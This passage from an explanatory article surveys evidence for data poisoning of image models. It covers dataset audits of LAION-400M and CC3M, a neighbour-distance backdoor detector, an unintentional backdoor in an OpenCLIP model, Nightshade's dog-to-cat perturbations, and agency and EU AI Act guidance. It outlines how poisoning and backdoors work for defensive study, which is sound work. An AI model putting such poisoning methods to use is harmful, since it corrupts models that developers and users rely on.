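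In LAION-400M, the researchers found over 175 million changed pictures and inspected a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes. None looked malicious, but the search could have missed some attacks. It could not find pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainer indexed them. The researchers also had only the original pictures' features, not the files, and ignored any picture whose features had hardly changed, so they might have missed a faint perturbation.

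A later search of CC3M did find something that works like a backdoor, although apparently nobody planted it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for pictures that lie in unusually empty parts of feature space (this is not the group behind MetaPoison). Let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from a picture $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. One of their scores compares this distance with the same distance for each of the $k$ neighbours $o$:

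$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)} .$$

If the distance is 0.6 for a picture and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, whereas a typical picture scores about 1. Such scores accurately identified planted backdoor pictures, even when those pictures made up only 0.01 per cent of the data. Cleaning a dataset the size of CC3M took 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

When the researchers applied their method to the original CC3M, they found an unintentional backdoor. A popular model publicly released by the OpenCLIP project had also learned it. An attacker could exploit such a backdoor without poisoning anything. Finding a backdoor in a published model therefore does not prove that somebody attacked it.

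There are confirmed cases of poisoning in other kinds of system. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. What had happened to Tay was obvious to everyone, but a classifier that mislabels one chosen photograph seems to have made an ordinary mistake, so the victim would probably never report it. Although the searches above found no confirmed case of a deliberately poisoned image classifier, they are therefore poor evidence that there has never been one.

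### Poisoning as protest

Some people openly publish perturbed pictures. Nightshade, which the group behind Fawkes released in January 2024, is a program for artists who object to companies training image generators on their work. For example, it alters a picture of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, while the caption is still "dog". A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The method is similar to feature collision, but it attacks a generator rather than a classifier.

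The Nightshade paper reported that, in a controlled experiment, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the images that a version of the generator Stable Diffusion produced for one prompt. Downloads of the program show that many people are willing to poison their pictures, but not that they have damaged any company's model. One objection to both Nightshade and Fawkes is that nobody can update a perturbation in a picture that a company has already copied.

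### What practitioners say

Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Geiping and colleagues note that the practitioners ranked data poisoning as the most serious attack on their machine-learning systems. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks that concerned them in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022).

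Neither survey can measure how common poisoning is, because practitioners can report only the attacks they have noticed, and clean-label attacks leave the labels and overall accuracy looking normal. The ranking in the 2020 survey shows which attack respondents feared most, which may depend on news stories as much as on experience. The samples also covered machine learning in general, so they provide little evidence about image classifiers.

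### What authorities ask for

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

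The agencies treat split-view poisoning as a practical threat and quote the same costs, $60 to about $1,000, as the 2023 study. The guidance is therefore not independent evidence that attacks happen. For web-scale datasets, its main recommendations are:

- Maintainers should publish a hash of every picture and regularly download the pictures again to look for changes.
- Users should check the hashes and discard whatever does not match.
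- Users of data without a trusted maintainer should accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.
- Organisations that cannot afford to check web-crawled data should not use it.

The agencies also recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from and of every later change. This record would help an investigator who finds one poisoned picture trace the other pictures from the same supplier. Huang and colleagues also recommend that no single source supply a large part of the training set or of any one class.

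The advice on detecting poison is less convincing. The agencies recommend removing statistical outliers before training, but such filters did little better than chance against gradient matching. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison, which may help less than expected if an attack needs a certain number of poisoned images rather than a certain share of the training data. They also suggest combining several models, hoping that the poison affects only some of them. The voting methods described earlier can guarantee this only because they train the models on separate data.

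The agencies advise operators to watch for sudden changes in performance, to distinguish an attack from the gradual decline of an ageing model. This could reveal an availability attack, but targeted poisoning hardly changes overall performance. The agencies acknowledge that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of large datasets.

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act makes protection against poisoning a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what the system is for and includes some uses of face recognition and some medical devices. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components and adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and requires no particular detector, so providers have to judge which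 measures are appropriate.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
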